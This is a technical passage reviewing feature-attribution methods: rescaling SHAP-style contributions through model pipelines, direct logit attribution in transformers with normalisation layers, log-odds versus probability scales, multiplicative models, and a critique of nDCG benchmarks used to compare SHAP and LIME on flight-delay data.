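Chen and colleagues tested the generalized rule on a simulated lending pipeline. They used data on homeowners who had applied for a line of credit, with the aim of predicting whether each applicant would repay within two years. They divided the features among three models:

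| Model | Type | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Boosted trees | Three features about when the applicant opened credit accounts |
| Credit score | Neural network | Nine features about the applicant's credit history and late payments |
| Bank model | Boosted trees | The two scores and the remaining features |

The researchers' fraud model was a stand-in that they trained to predict repayment instead of fraud. They removed an external risk estimate from the original data because it was itself an opaque score.

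An explanation of the bank model alone showed that the two scores were extremely important. This wouldn't help a rejected applicant much, because the applicant can't see what the scores depend on. The researchers then used the generalized rule to divide each score's contribution among its inputs. They found that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since a recent missed payment.

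The three institutions wouldn't need to share their models. The bank would calculate each score's contribution and send it to the company that produced the score. That company would divide the contribution among its own features and return the results. All three would have to cooperate and use the same baseline applicants. SHAP and LIME, by contrast, need to run the whole pipeline on altered inputs, so someone would need access to all three models.

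For the evaluation, Chen and colleagues explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baselines. Of the 22 features, they took the five with the largest positive contributions and replaced them one at a time with baseline values. If the contributions are good, the predicted chance of repayment should fall quickly. They repeated the test with the largest negative contributions, where the prediction should rise.

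G-DeepSHAP performed about as well on the test as the best methods, Kernel SHAP and IME, which both estimate Shapley values by sampling, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast. In a separate experiment, a neural network extracted features from images of digits, and boosted trees used those features to classify the digits. G-DeepSHAP outperformed Kernel SHAP and LIME there and roughly matched IME.

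These tests are good evidence that the rule finds influential features, but weaker evidence that the sizes of the contributions are right. The replacement test uses contributions only to choose and order features, so in the (2a + b)³ example, contributions of 18 and 9 would get the same score as 17 and 10.

### Direct logit attribution

Language models are a different test of proportional sharing because they combine a real sum with a scaling factor that the model itself computes. Most language models are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. At each position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and the transformer's components add their outputs to this list in turn. These components include attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and MLPs, small networks that process one position at a time.

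At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. If nothing else happened, each logit would be a sum with one term per component. But the model first passes the residual stream r through a normalisation layer:

LN(r) = γ × (r − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in r, and γ and β are constants learned in training. Every component affects σ, so the logit is no longer a sum of separate effects.

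Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by holding the standard deviation σ at its value from the actual run. It divides each component's output by that σ and then applies the matrix. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 study of a model that plays the board game Othello, treats σ as a constant, which makes the layer linear without changing the result of the run.

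Apart from constants such as β, the contributions sum to the logit. They have a stronger basis than Additive CBR's because the model added these outputs together and divided them by this σ. However, changing a component would also change σ, which the fixed factor does not account for.

For example, suppose a simplified normalisation layer divides a two-number vector by its Euclidean length, and the score is the first number in the result. Component A adds (3, 0) and component B adds (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

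| Component | Contribution with the length fixed | Score if we remove it | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |

B adds nothing to the first number, so its contribution is zero. But B lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 by making the list longer. The contributions are complete, but they don't predict how the score changes when we remove B.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. To find the direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculated σ. Across 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average difference between the two measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect.

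### Language models without normalisation layers

Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ in one layer with a fixed average, trained the model briefly to let it adapt, and moved to the next layer. Replacing σ in all the layers at once ruined the model.

Direct logit attribution already uses the correct σ for each text. Its error comes from the change in σ when a component is removed, which can be large even if σ is similar across ordinary texts. An earlier paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), explains that a constant σ seemed plausible because researchers had noticed that σ varies little between texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens.

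Direct logit attribution necessarily had zero error in the version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation, because the contribution and the direct effect are equal when the last steps are linear. The extra training can't explain the improvement, since a control model that kept its normalisation layers through the same training had an error of 58%.

Removing the layers made the models' predictions only slightly worse in most tests. On a filtered collection of texts, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. But the largest model predicted a few unusual texts in the unfiltered collection very badly, which raised its average loss there from 2.4 to 130.

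Two papers removed normalisation in other ways. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisation layers in a modified model of GPT-2's size, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually replaced the layers with learned scaling factors that don't depend on the input. It found that the last normalisation layer also limits the size of the logits. Without it, training pushes the logits to grow unless the designer adds a penalty.

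A model without normalisation is an imperfect stand-in for the original. Baroni and colleagues found that such models were overconfident and traced part of this to "confidence neurons" in the last MLP. These neurons add about the same amount to every logit, which by itself wouldn't change the predicted probabilities. Replacing any of the top three with its average output increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but not in the version without normalisation. The neurons work mainly by changing σ, so an analysis that holds σ fixed misses most of their effect.

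### Fixed attention, activations and gates

Some methods trace contributions further back, through all the layers of a transformer. They have to deal with several more factors that depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules that extend layer-wise relevance propagation to these parts of the model:

| Part of the model | What it computes | What the rule does |
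|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A list divided by σ | Holds σ fixed |
| Attention head | A weighted sum over positions | Holds the weights fixed |
| Activation function | An input times a factor that depends on it | Holds the factor fixed |
| Gate | A product of two signals | Halves the contribution of each signal |

The first three rules make each part linear for the run being explained. The rule for activations is the same as DeepLIFT's rescale rule with a reference of zero, because its fixed factor is the output divided by the input.

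Gates need different treatment because both signals carry information from the input. For the product ab at (2, 3), gradient times input gives 6 to a and 6 to b, a total of 12, which is twice the output of 6. Halving both gives 3 and 3, which are also the Shapley values against a baseline of zero.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Doubling every number in the residual stream also doubles σ, which leaves the normalised list unchanged, so gradient times input always sums to about zero across a normalisation layer. In the earlier example, it gives 0.384 to A and −0.384 to B, although the score is 0.6. Holding the length fixed restores the total by giving 0.6 to A and nothing to B, but the result no longer shows that increasing B would lower the score.

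RelP uses these rules to approximate activation patching, an experiment that replaces a component's output with its output from a different text and measures how the prediction changes. Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching needs only three passes through the model, two forward and one backward. It estimates each component's effect by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient. RelP also needs three passes, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient from these rules.

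Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two shortcuts, RelP and attribution patching, with actual patching in eight language models. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient. For the MLPs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP did better across the models, with the largest gains for the MLPs and the residual stream.

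Holding factors fixed can make an approximation more accurate, even though the real factors change when a component is patched. The gradient in a deep network can be so erratic that ignoring part of it helps. However, correlation measures only whether the pattern of effects is right, so a method that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

Normalisation may not be the main source of the gradient's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on a similar task in GPT-2 Small and found no improvement after they removed the normalisation layers. They suspect that the model's other nonlinear parts cause the errors. If they are right, RelP's advantage may come largely from its rules for attention and activations, but the comparison tested only complete methods, so it doesn't show how much each rule contributes.

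Holding attention weights fixed also leaves out how the input determines those weights. Suppose a head copies the name "Mary" because a second mention of "John" has directed its attention away from that name. With the weights fixed, the head's contribution goes entirely to the position it copied from. The second "John" gets no credit, although changing that word could make the model choose another name.

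Researchers still use these approximations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of which components language models use for particular tasks, holds the normalisation scale and attention weights constant when calculating relevance.

We can measure how much holding a factor fixed changes a result by running the same experiment with the factor fixed and with it free to vary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small, whose contributions grow when researchers disable the heads that normally supply a name. Disabling those heads also changes σ in later layers, which might have caused the growth. When the researchers held σ at its values from the intact model, the backups kept 81% of their growth. The other heads' contributions had barely changed on average with σ free to vary, but they fell with σ fixed, so the change in σ had been offsetting that fall.

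## Can contributions be rescaled from log-odds to probabilities?

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It computes a weighted sum of the features and treats the sum as the log-odds of the outcome:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first formula is additive, so relative to a baseline b, feature j contributes exactly wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ) to the log-odds. Naive Bayes is also additive in log-odds. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the naive Bayes terms match the classifier's Shapley values up to a fixed shift, which makes such terms candidates for benchmarks.

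The second formula, the sigmoid, converts the log-odds into a probability and is not additive. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 increases the probability by 0.231, from 0.500 to 0.731, but raising them from 3 to 4 increases it by only 0.029, from 0.953 to 0.982. Each feature's effect on the probability therefore depends on the values of the others, so the features interact on the probability scale even though they don't interact in log-odds.

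A borrower will find "this adds 12 percentage points to your estimated risk" easier to understand than "this adds 1 to your log-odds". But exact contributions to a probability can take a long time to compute. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, note that Shapley values for log-odds follow immediately from the sum, while exact Shapley values for the probability are #P-hard in general, even if the features are independent, so no known algorithm can compute them quickly for every model with many features. Rescaling the log-odds contributions is a faster alternative.

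### One factor for each input and baseline

The scaling factor is the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds:

factor = (p(x) − p(b)) / (z(x) − z(b))

Multiplying each log-odds contribution by the sigmoid's average slope between the baseline and the input makes the contributions sum to p(x) − p(b). This is the generalized rescale rule for a chain whose last model is the sigmoid.

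The table compares the results with exact Shapley values for three inputs. The baseline probability is 0.5 in each case, so the baseline log-odds are 0.

| Log-odds contributions | Final probability | Factor | Rescaled contributions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.247 | 0.074, 0.025 | 0.074, 0.025 |
| 3, 1 | 0.982 | 0.121 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.35, 0.13 |
| 4, −3.9 | 0.525 | 0.250 | 1.00, −0.97 | 0.49, −0.47 |

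In the first row, the log-odds stay in a range where the sigmoid is almost straight, so one slope fits both features. In the second row, the Shapley calculation adds the features in both orders and averages the results. The first feature adds 0.453 when added first and 0.251 when added second, an average of 0.35. The second feature adds 0.231 or 0.029, an average of 0.13. Rescaling gives the first feature only about 0.01 too much, because its larger step covers more of the flat part of the curve.

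Chen and colleagues use the factor to convert explanations from TreeSHAP, the exact Shapley method for decision trees. Boosted-tree classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs to get log-odds, so TreeSHAP's contributions are in log-odds too. When there are many baselines, the comparison with each one has its own factor, and the averaged contributions sum to the predicted probability minus the baselines' average probability. The same procedure works for other functions of the log-odds. Chen and colleagues also explain a model's loss this way, with the change in loss as the numerator.

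### When contributions oppose each other

Rescaling fails badly in the third row of the table. The contributions of 4 and −3.9 nearly cancel, so the log-odds end only 0.1 above the baseline of 0. The sigmoid is steepest in this range, with a slope of about 0.25. Rescaling multiplies each contribution by that slope, so the contribution of 4 becomes about 1. But moving the log-odds from 0 to 4 raises the probability by only 0.48, because the sigmoid flattens as the log-odds increase.

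Rescaling can even give impossible results, since no feature can change a probability by more than 1. For example, log-odds contributions of 10 and −9.9 would become about 2.50 and −2.47. This can't happen if all the contributions have the same sign, because each is then a fraction of the actual change in probability. If contributions of 4 and −4 cancel exactly, DeepLIFT's fallback of using the slope still gives 1 and −1, while the zero convention hides both effects.

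Large opposing contributions are common. For example, a loan applicant may have a long, clean payment history and a heavy debt load, and end up close to the average risk.

Separating the contributions by sign, as DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule does, removes much of the error. Chen and colleagues describe the rescale rule and RevealCancel as approximations that find the Shapley value of each group of features and divide it in proportion to the features' terms. The rescale rule puts all the features in one group, while RevealCancel uses one group for positive contributions and another for negative ones. With contributions of 4 and −3.9, each RevealCancel group has a single feature, so the rule gives the exact Shapley values. The next table shows a three-feature case, with the 4 split into 3 and 1.

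| Log-odds contribution | One group | Two groups | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| −3.9 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.54 |

Before rounding, every column sums to 0.025. Two groups give much better estimates than one, though the estimates are still too small for all three features. More groups would reduce the error, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

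### How averaging can reorder features

When Chen and colleagues rescaled TreeSHAP's explanations of a model from log-odds to probabilities, the order of the most important features changed. They say this is expected because the mapping from log-odds to probability is nonlinear, but nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the change. The sigmoid always rises, so for one input and one baseline, rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive factor, which preserves their order and signs.

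The order can change when we average over several cases, because each case has its own factor. Suppose two applicants are compared with a baseline probability of 0.5:

| | Log-odds contributions of A and B | Factor | Rescaled contributions of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 6, 3 | 0.056 | 0.33, 0.17 |
| Applicant 2 | 1, 3 | 0.121 | 0.12, 0.36 |
| Average | 3.5, 3 | | 0.23, 0.26 |

On average, feature A is more important in log-odds and feature B is more important in probability. A's average in log-odds depends mostly on its contribution of 6 for applicant 1, whose probability is so close to 1 that extra log-odds barely change it. Applicant 1 therefore has a smaller rescaling factor, which reduces that applicant's weight in the probability average.

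Averaging over baselines can also make the most important feature for a single input depend on whether we use log-odds or probabilities. If an applicant has log-odds of 0 and we compare them with baselines at −9 and −4, the two rescaling factors are again 0.056 and 0.121, and the table's numbers would then describe that one applicant.

Converting contributions from log-odds to probabilities is unlikely to change their order if the conversion factors vary little between baselines. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain why a model declined an applicant by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed. In their simulation, the log-odds of these people are all within 0.3 of the cutoff. They keep the contributions in log-odds, but converting them to probabilities would rarely change the leading reason, because each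 declined applicant would have almost the same factor for every comparison. They also consider recalibration, in which a lender replaces the log-odds z with a + cz to make the predicted probabilities more accurate. If c is positive and the comparison group stays the same, this multiplies all the contributions by c and leaves the leading reason unchanged.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The average of several probabilities generally differs from the probability at the average log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example with two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. But the probabilities for 0 and 4 are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. A probability of 0.74 corresponds to log-odds of 1.05, not 2.

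The difference matters to them because they want to measure how much a credit characteristic reveals about default once the rest of the record is known. They call this conditional weight of evidence, and define it as the log-odds of default when the characteristic is known minus the log-odds when it isn't. For example, if learning about an applicant's credit-card debt raises the probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4. The odds have grown by a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or about 0.81.

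The probability without the characteristic is the average probability among applicants who share the rest of the record. If half of them have a default probability of 0.50 and half have 0.98, a lender should expect 74% to default, so the right starting point is log-odds of 1.05. Ordinary Shapley values for a log-odds output average the log-odds instead and start from 2. For an applicant whose full record gives log-odds of 1.5, the characteristic therefore raises the log-odds of default by 0.45 from the first starting point but lowers them by 0.5 from the second.

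The gap between the two averages also breaks a tempting shortcut for rescaling. SHAP's contributions in log-odds sum to z(x) minus the average log-odds. To make them sum to p(x) minus the average probability, we could multiply them all by

(p(x) − average p) / (z(x) − average z)

For the same applicant and baselines, the numerator is 0.818 − 0.741 = 0.077 and the denominator is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The factor is −0.15, so every contribution changes sign, and features that raise the risk appear to lower it. Chen and colleagues' procedure avoids this error by applying a separate factor for each baseline before averaging. Another solution is to replace the average probability with 0.88, the probability at the average log-odds. The factor is then always positive, but the contributions add up to the difference from 0.88 rather than from the group's average risk.

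### How often the scales disagree

Even exact Shapley values can give different impressions of the same model on different scales. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares three outputs of simple probability models: the log-odds, the probability, and the decision to accept or reject. Each model has two independent, normally distributed features that don't interact in log-odds.

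Their first finding is that a feature with an average value, which always contributes zero in log-odds, can have a positive contribution in probability. For example, an applicant with log-odds of 2 might be compared with two baselines, at 0 and 4, that differ from the applicant only in that feature. The log-odds contributions are +2 and −2, which average zero. The probability contributions are +0.38 and −0.10, which average +0.14, because the sigmoid is steeper between 0 and 2 than between 2 and 4.

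Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings. The table shows how often a feature's contribution had different signs in log-odds and in probability, or the most important feature differed between the two, when the average log-odds were zero.

| Standard deviations of the two log-odds terms | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
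| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

In the first row, all the predictions lie on a nearly straight part of the sigmoid, so the two scales agree. In the last row, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, and explaining the probability becomes nearly the same as explaining the decision. The middle row is the most realistic for a credit model. When the average log-odds rose to 1 in that setting, the disagreements increased to 10.71% and 5.53%. The scales are therefore likely to disagree more when one outcome, such as repaying a loan, is much more common than the alternative.

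The probability scale also gives relatively more importance to features that vary a lot. When one feature's log-odds term varied five times as much as the other's, that feature was five times as important in log-odds, averaged over all cases, but 6.4 times as important in probability. Kumar and Chandran explain this with an example in which two features each add 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds, and the bank accepts anyone whose log-odds are above zero. If the first feature varies widely and the second hardly varies, knowing the first almost determines the decision, but knowing only the second does not, because the first could still outweigh it.

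Rescaling with a single average applicant as the baseline would miss all these disagreements, because multiplying the log-odds contributions by a positive factor doesn't change their signs or order. Averaging over many baselines can reproduce the disagreements, as it did with the +0.14 above.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people will use. A bank estimating its expected default rate would explain the probability, while a bank explaining a rejection would explain the decision. However, the decision's Shapley values jump at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

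Staying in log-odds may also be better when a model is very confident. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied language models that choose between fixed answers and return only probabilities, often above 0.95 for the top answer. If two words both support an answer, deleting one might reduce the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence. The probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability makes both words look unimportant.

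Delaunay ran Kernel SHAP on both scales, after limiting probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 because log-odds become infinite at 0 and 1. Log-odds gave no consistent benefit on natural text. In tests with planted rules, log-odds were better at showing when either of two cues was enough for an answer, but worse at showing when the model needed both. Saturation is therefore a good reason to check log-odds, but neither scale is better for every kind of interaction.

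### Models that multiply

Some models multiply one factor per feature. An insurer might start from a base premium, for example, and multiply it by 1.5 for a young driver and by 0.8 for a safe car. Taking logarithms turns the product into an exact sum, and a scaling factor converts the terms back into money. If y is the prediction and y₀ the baseline prediction, the factor is

L = (y − y₀) / (ln y − ln y₀)

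This quantity, L, is the logarithmic mean of y and y₀. A feature whose factor changes from u₀ to u contributes L × ln(u/u₀). Energy economists use the same formula, called the logarithmic mean Divisia index, to divide changes in energy use among their causes.

Suppose a shop's revenue is the number of items sold times the price. Sales rise from 10 to 20 and the price rises from 10 to 15, so revenue grows from 100 to 300. The rescaling factor is the change in revenue divided by the change in its logarithm, which is 200/ln 3, or about 182. Sales therefore contribute 182 × ln 2 = 126.2 and the price contributes 182 × ln 1.5 = 73.8. The Shapley values, which average each contribution over the two possible orders of change, are 125 and 75. Sales add 100 if they change first and 150 if they change second, while the price adds 50 if it changes first and 100 if it changes second.

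The logarithmic mean is less sensitive than the Shapley value to how we divide up the factors. If we write the number of items sold as customers times items per customer, with customers rising from 4 to 5 and items per customer from 2.5 to 4, the price still contributes 73.8 under the logarithmic mean. Its Shapley value falls from 75 to 73.75 because there are now three factors to put in order instead of two.

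Opposing changes cause errors here too, but rescaling understates the effects, because the exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, whereas the sigmoid flattens. If sales rise twentyfold and the price falls to a twentieth, revenue stays at 100. The limit of L is 100, so the rescaled contributions are about 300 and −300. The Shapley values are 997.5 and −997.5, because sales would add 1,900 at the old price. The error is small for moderate changes. If sales double and the price falls from 10 to 5.1, the rescaled contributions are 70 and −68, compared with Shapley values of 75.5 and −73.5.

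A product doesn't need an approximation, however. Mohammadi and colleagues show that if feature j multiplies the baseline output by uⱼ, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = y₀ (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt

where the product runs over all the other features. (They state the formula for a baseline output of 1.) The variable t is the chance that each other feature is already present, and the integral averages over all values of t. For the shop's sales, this gives 100 × 1 × 1.25 = 125. The function inside the integral is a polynomial, so evaluating it at half as many points as there are features, rounded up, gives the exact answer.

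One test used a survival model with 396,065 features. The exact calculation took about five minutes per patient, and allowing an error of up to one millionth in each Shapley value reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The method also works for logistic regression if we explain the odds, p/(1 − p), because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. For example, log-odds contributions of 3 and 1 multiply the odds by 20.1 and 2.7, raising them from 1 to 54.6. The Shapley values for the odds are 35.5 and 18.1, so the first feature gets 66% of the total, compared with 75% in log-odds and 73% in probability.

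### Contributions that stay multiplicative

X-SHAP leaves out the conversion back to a sum. Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, define contributions that multiply to the prediction:

y = ψ₀ × ψ₁ × ψ₂ × … × ψ_m

Each ψⱼ is the exponential of feature j's Shapley value for the logarithm of the prediction. In the shop example, the contributions are 2 and 1.5, and 100 × 2 × 1.5 = 300. A contribution of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and one below 1 lowers it.

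The baseline ψ₀ is the geometric mean of the reference predictions, which is the exponential of their average logarithm. For reference premiums of 100 and 400, it is 200, while the ordinary average is 250. A customer whose premium is 220 would have contributions that multiply to 1.1, even though the premium is below the ordinary average. If we also want contributions in money, we can multiply each ln ψⱼ by the logarithmic mean of y and ψ₀. Unlike the factor in the credit example, this one can't be negative, because the baseline matches the scale of the averaging.

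The method works with any model whose predictions are positive. Bouneder and colleagues applied it to random forests and boosted trees that predicted house prices, the progression of diabetes and the cost of car accidents. For one house, the prediction was 0.91 times the baseline. A measure of the residents' social status multiplied the baseline by 0.91, the age of the local housing multiplied it by 1.02, and the other features accounted for the rest. The products matched the predictions almost perfectly, and the contributions became stable once the algorithm had sampled more than 500 sets of features. These checks show that the calculation works, but Bouneder and colleagues didn't test whether insurers or their customers understand contributions that multiply better than contributions that add.

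X-SHAP is exact for multiplicative models, such as the standard regression models for insurance claims, but it has the same difficulty with sums that SHAP has with products. Suppose the model is a + b, and a rises from 1 to 3 while b rises from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 2 to 5. Raising a multiplies the output by 2 if a changes first and by 1.67 if it changes second. X-SHAP averages the logarithms of these factors, which gives a factor of 1.83 for a and, by the same method, 1.37 for b. The two multiply to 2.5, which matches the change in the output, but they don't show that a always adds 2 and b always adds 1.

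## What have rescaled attributions shown when used to judge SHAP and LIME?

Two studies have used feature contributions from Additive CBR as a benchmark, treating them as correct in order to score SHAP and LIME. Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tested the two methods on real flights, and Islam and colleagues (2025) tested them on synthetic flights. Across all the test flights, LIME agreed with the benchmark slightly more than SHAP did in the first study, and slightly less in the second. Islam and colleagues concluded that SHAP is the better method for regression.

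### Real flights

The 2022 study used data from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Each record describes a flight's plan and status, its previous leg, the weather and any traffic restrictions in 42 features. Ahmed and colleagues trained XGBoost on 5,903,743 records from May to August 2019 and tested it on 158,147 records from the first five days of September and October.

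The nearest-neighbour model's average error was 5.88 minutes, compared with 9.22 for XGBoost. It came within two minutes of the actual delay in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for XGBoost. Ahmed and colleagues chose it as the benchmark because it was more accurate and easier to interpret.

The accuracy comparison may have favoured the nearest-neighbour model. XGBoost had to predict flights from months that were not in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each case from all the others, but they don't specify which cases were included. If the test days were included, the model could have averaged flights from the same morning. It might even have used other records of the same flight, because the data contain messages from up to six hours before departure.

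### Scoring a ranking

Both studies measured agreement by comparing the order in which two methods rank the features. Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), comes from research on search engines. Each item has a gain, which is larger for items that belong nearer the top. The measure divides the gain of the item in position i by a number that grows with i, then adds up the results:

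DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

A perfect order has an nDCG of 1. Suppose the benchmark ranks three features and gives them gains of 3, 2 and 1. The best order has a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. An explanation that swaps the first two features has a DCG of 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, so its nDCG is 0.92. An explanation that reverses the whole list still has an nDCG of 0.79.

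Ahmed and colleagues calculated nDCG against Additive CBR and, for reference, against the global weights alone. They repeated the calculation on the flights with the most accurate predictions.

| Test cases | SHAP, Additive CBR | LIME, Additive CBR | SHAP, global weights | LIME, global weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 158,147 | 0.806 | 0.819 | 0.74 or 0.806 | 0.882 |
| Best 100,650 | 0.813 | 0.805 | 0.722 | 0.847 |
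| Best 67,495 | 0.817 | 0.773 | 0.717 | 0.800 |

Measured against Additive CBR, LIME scored higher than SHAP on the full set (0.82 to 0.81), but SHAP scored higher on the smallest set (0.82 to 0.77).

The paper gives two values for SHAP's agreement with the global weights on all cases, 0.74 in one table and 0.806 in another. The 0.74 is probably right. The other two scores in that column are about 0.72, and 0.806 is also SHAP's score against Additive CBR, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. The 2023 version by Ahmed and colleagues, which corrected the scaling formula, still contains both values.

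Ahmed and colleagues suggested that LIME's ranking scores might have fallen because its totals failed to match XGBoost's predictions. But the scores fell on the smaller sets, where the average gap between LIME's totals and those predictions shrank from 8.62 minutes to 3.13. They also wrote that the results could not establish that either method's contributions were valid.

### Synthetic flights

Islam and colleagues wanted a benchmark that researchers could share without releasing confidential flight records. They built it in four steps:

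1. They grouped the original flights into clusters, using a distance that can match sequences of events running at different speeds. Three standard methods disagreed about how many clusters to use, so they chose six because the clusters' average delays were then clearly separated.
2. They picked 300 flights from each cluster as seeds and made 100 altered copies of each, for a total of 180,000. They added random noise with a mean of zero to the 17 continuous features and left the categorical ones unchanged.
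3. They gave each copy a delay drawn at random from the range of delays in its cluster.
4. They trained XGBoost on 144,000 of the copies and kept 36,000 for testing.

To check the result, they compared the distribution of each continuous feature with the original, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The average was about 0.10, which they contrasted with 0.20 for the synthetic data of Liu, Neiswanger and colleagues (2021), although the two figures describe different data sets. The check shows that individual features look realistic, but it doesn't test whether they still relate to the delay as they did in the original flights.

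On the 36,000 test flights, the average error was 0.152 for XGBoost and 0.167 for the nearest-neighbour model. The two models' predictions never differed by more than 1.22 minutes, so Islam and colleagues call them functionally equivalent. (They also report an error of 9.9 minutes for XGBoost after tuning, without explaining the difference. The chosen settings are the same as in 2022, so that figure may come from the original flights.)

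SHAP's average nDCG against Additive CBR was 0.852 (standard deviation 0.038) and LIME's was 0.844 (standard deviation 0.039). In the overall ranking of continuous features, SHAP had the same top five as the benchmark, in a different order, while LIME's top five included three of the benchmark's.

Islam and colleagues give three experimental reasons for trusting the benchmark. Its predictions match XGBoost's. Its feature rankings within each cluster resemble its ranking for the whole data set. And changing the features it ranks highest alters XGBoost's predictions more than changing the ones it ranks lowest.

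### What a random order would score

An nDCG of 0.85 may not indicate strong agreement, because a random order can also score well. Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, point out that this can happen when most of the items in a search are relevant. They propose adjusting each score for the expected score of a random ranking. When they did this on two public collections of search results, some statistically significant differences between ranking methods disappeared and others emerged.

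The number of items also affects nDCG scores. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013), which both flight studies cite, proves that standard nDCG approaches 1 for any ranking method as the number of items grows.

If we know the gains, we can calculate the exact average score of a random order of 42 features. Neither study states the gains, so the table shows several possibilities.

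| Gains, from the top feature down | Average nDCG of a random order |
|---|---|
| 42, 41, 40, …, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/42 | 0.54 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.35 |
| 1 for the top feature, 0 for the rest | 0.27 |

If the researchers used ranks as gains, as in the first row, a completely reversed list would still score 0.66, and the 2025 scores are barely better than chance. SHAP's 0.852 is about 13% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, and LIME's 0.844 about 8%. The 2022 scores on all flights, 0.806 and 0.819, would be slightly below chance.

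Two details suggest that the first row is the relevant one. Islam and colleagues say they calculated the scores from the order of the features in Additive CBR, which sounds like ranks. Also, when ranks are used as gains, the scores of random orders have a standard deviation of 0.039, almost the same as the published figures. Using only the 17 continuous features would leave the random average at about 0.83. But if the gains were the contributions themselves, and a few features dominated, the same scores would show substantial agreement. Publishing the score of a shuffled list next to the SHAP and LIME scores would settle the question.

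The gap of 0.008 between SHAP and LIME is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A gap that small can still be statistically reliable with 36,000 test flights, but these flights are copies of at most 1,800 seeds and so are far from independent. If the gap is real, SHAP is closer to the benchmark on average, while LIME is closer for many individual flights.

The overlap among the top five features is better evidence of agreement. Two random sets of five out of 17 features would match once in 6,188 tries on average. But SHAP explains XGBoost, and the benchmark takes its weights from XGBoost's importances, so we would expect their overall rankings to be similar even if the benchmark divided individual predictions badly.

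### A ranking that doesn't depend on the prediction

A positive scaling factor doesn't change the order of the features, so it has no effect on nDCG. Even if the gains are the contributions themselves, the factor multiplies both the DCG and the best possible DCG, so it cancels.

The ranking benchmark is therefore each feature's value times its global importance, and doesn't include the nearest-neighbour prediction. If we replaced the nearest-neighbour model with one that predicts a ten-minute delay for every flight, every nDCG score in both studies would stay the same, provided that the original predictions were positive. Ahmed and colleagues give the model's accuracy as the reason for using it as a benchmark, but that accuracy doesn't affect the ranking scores.

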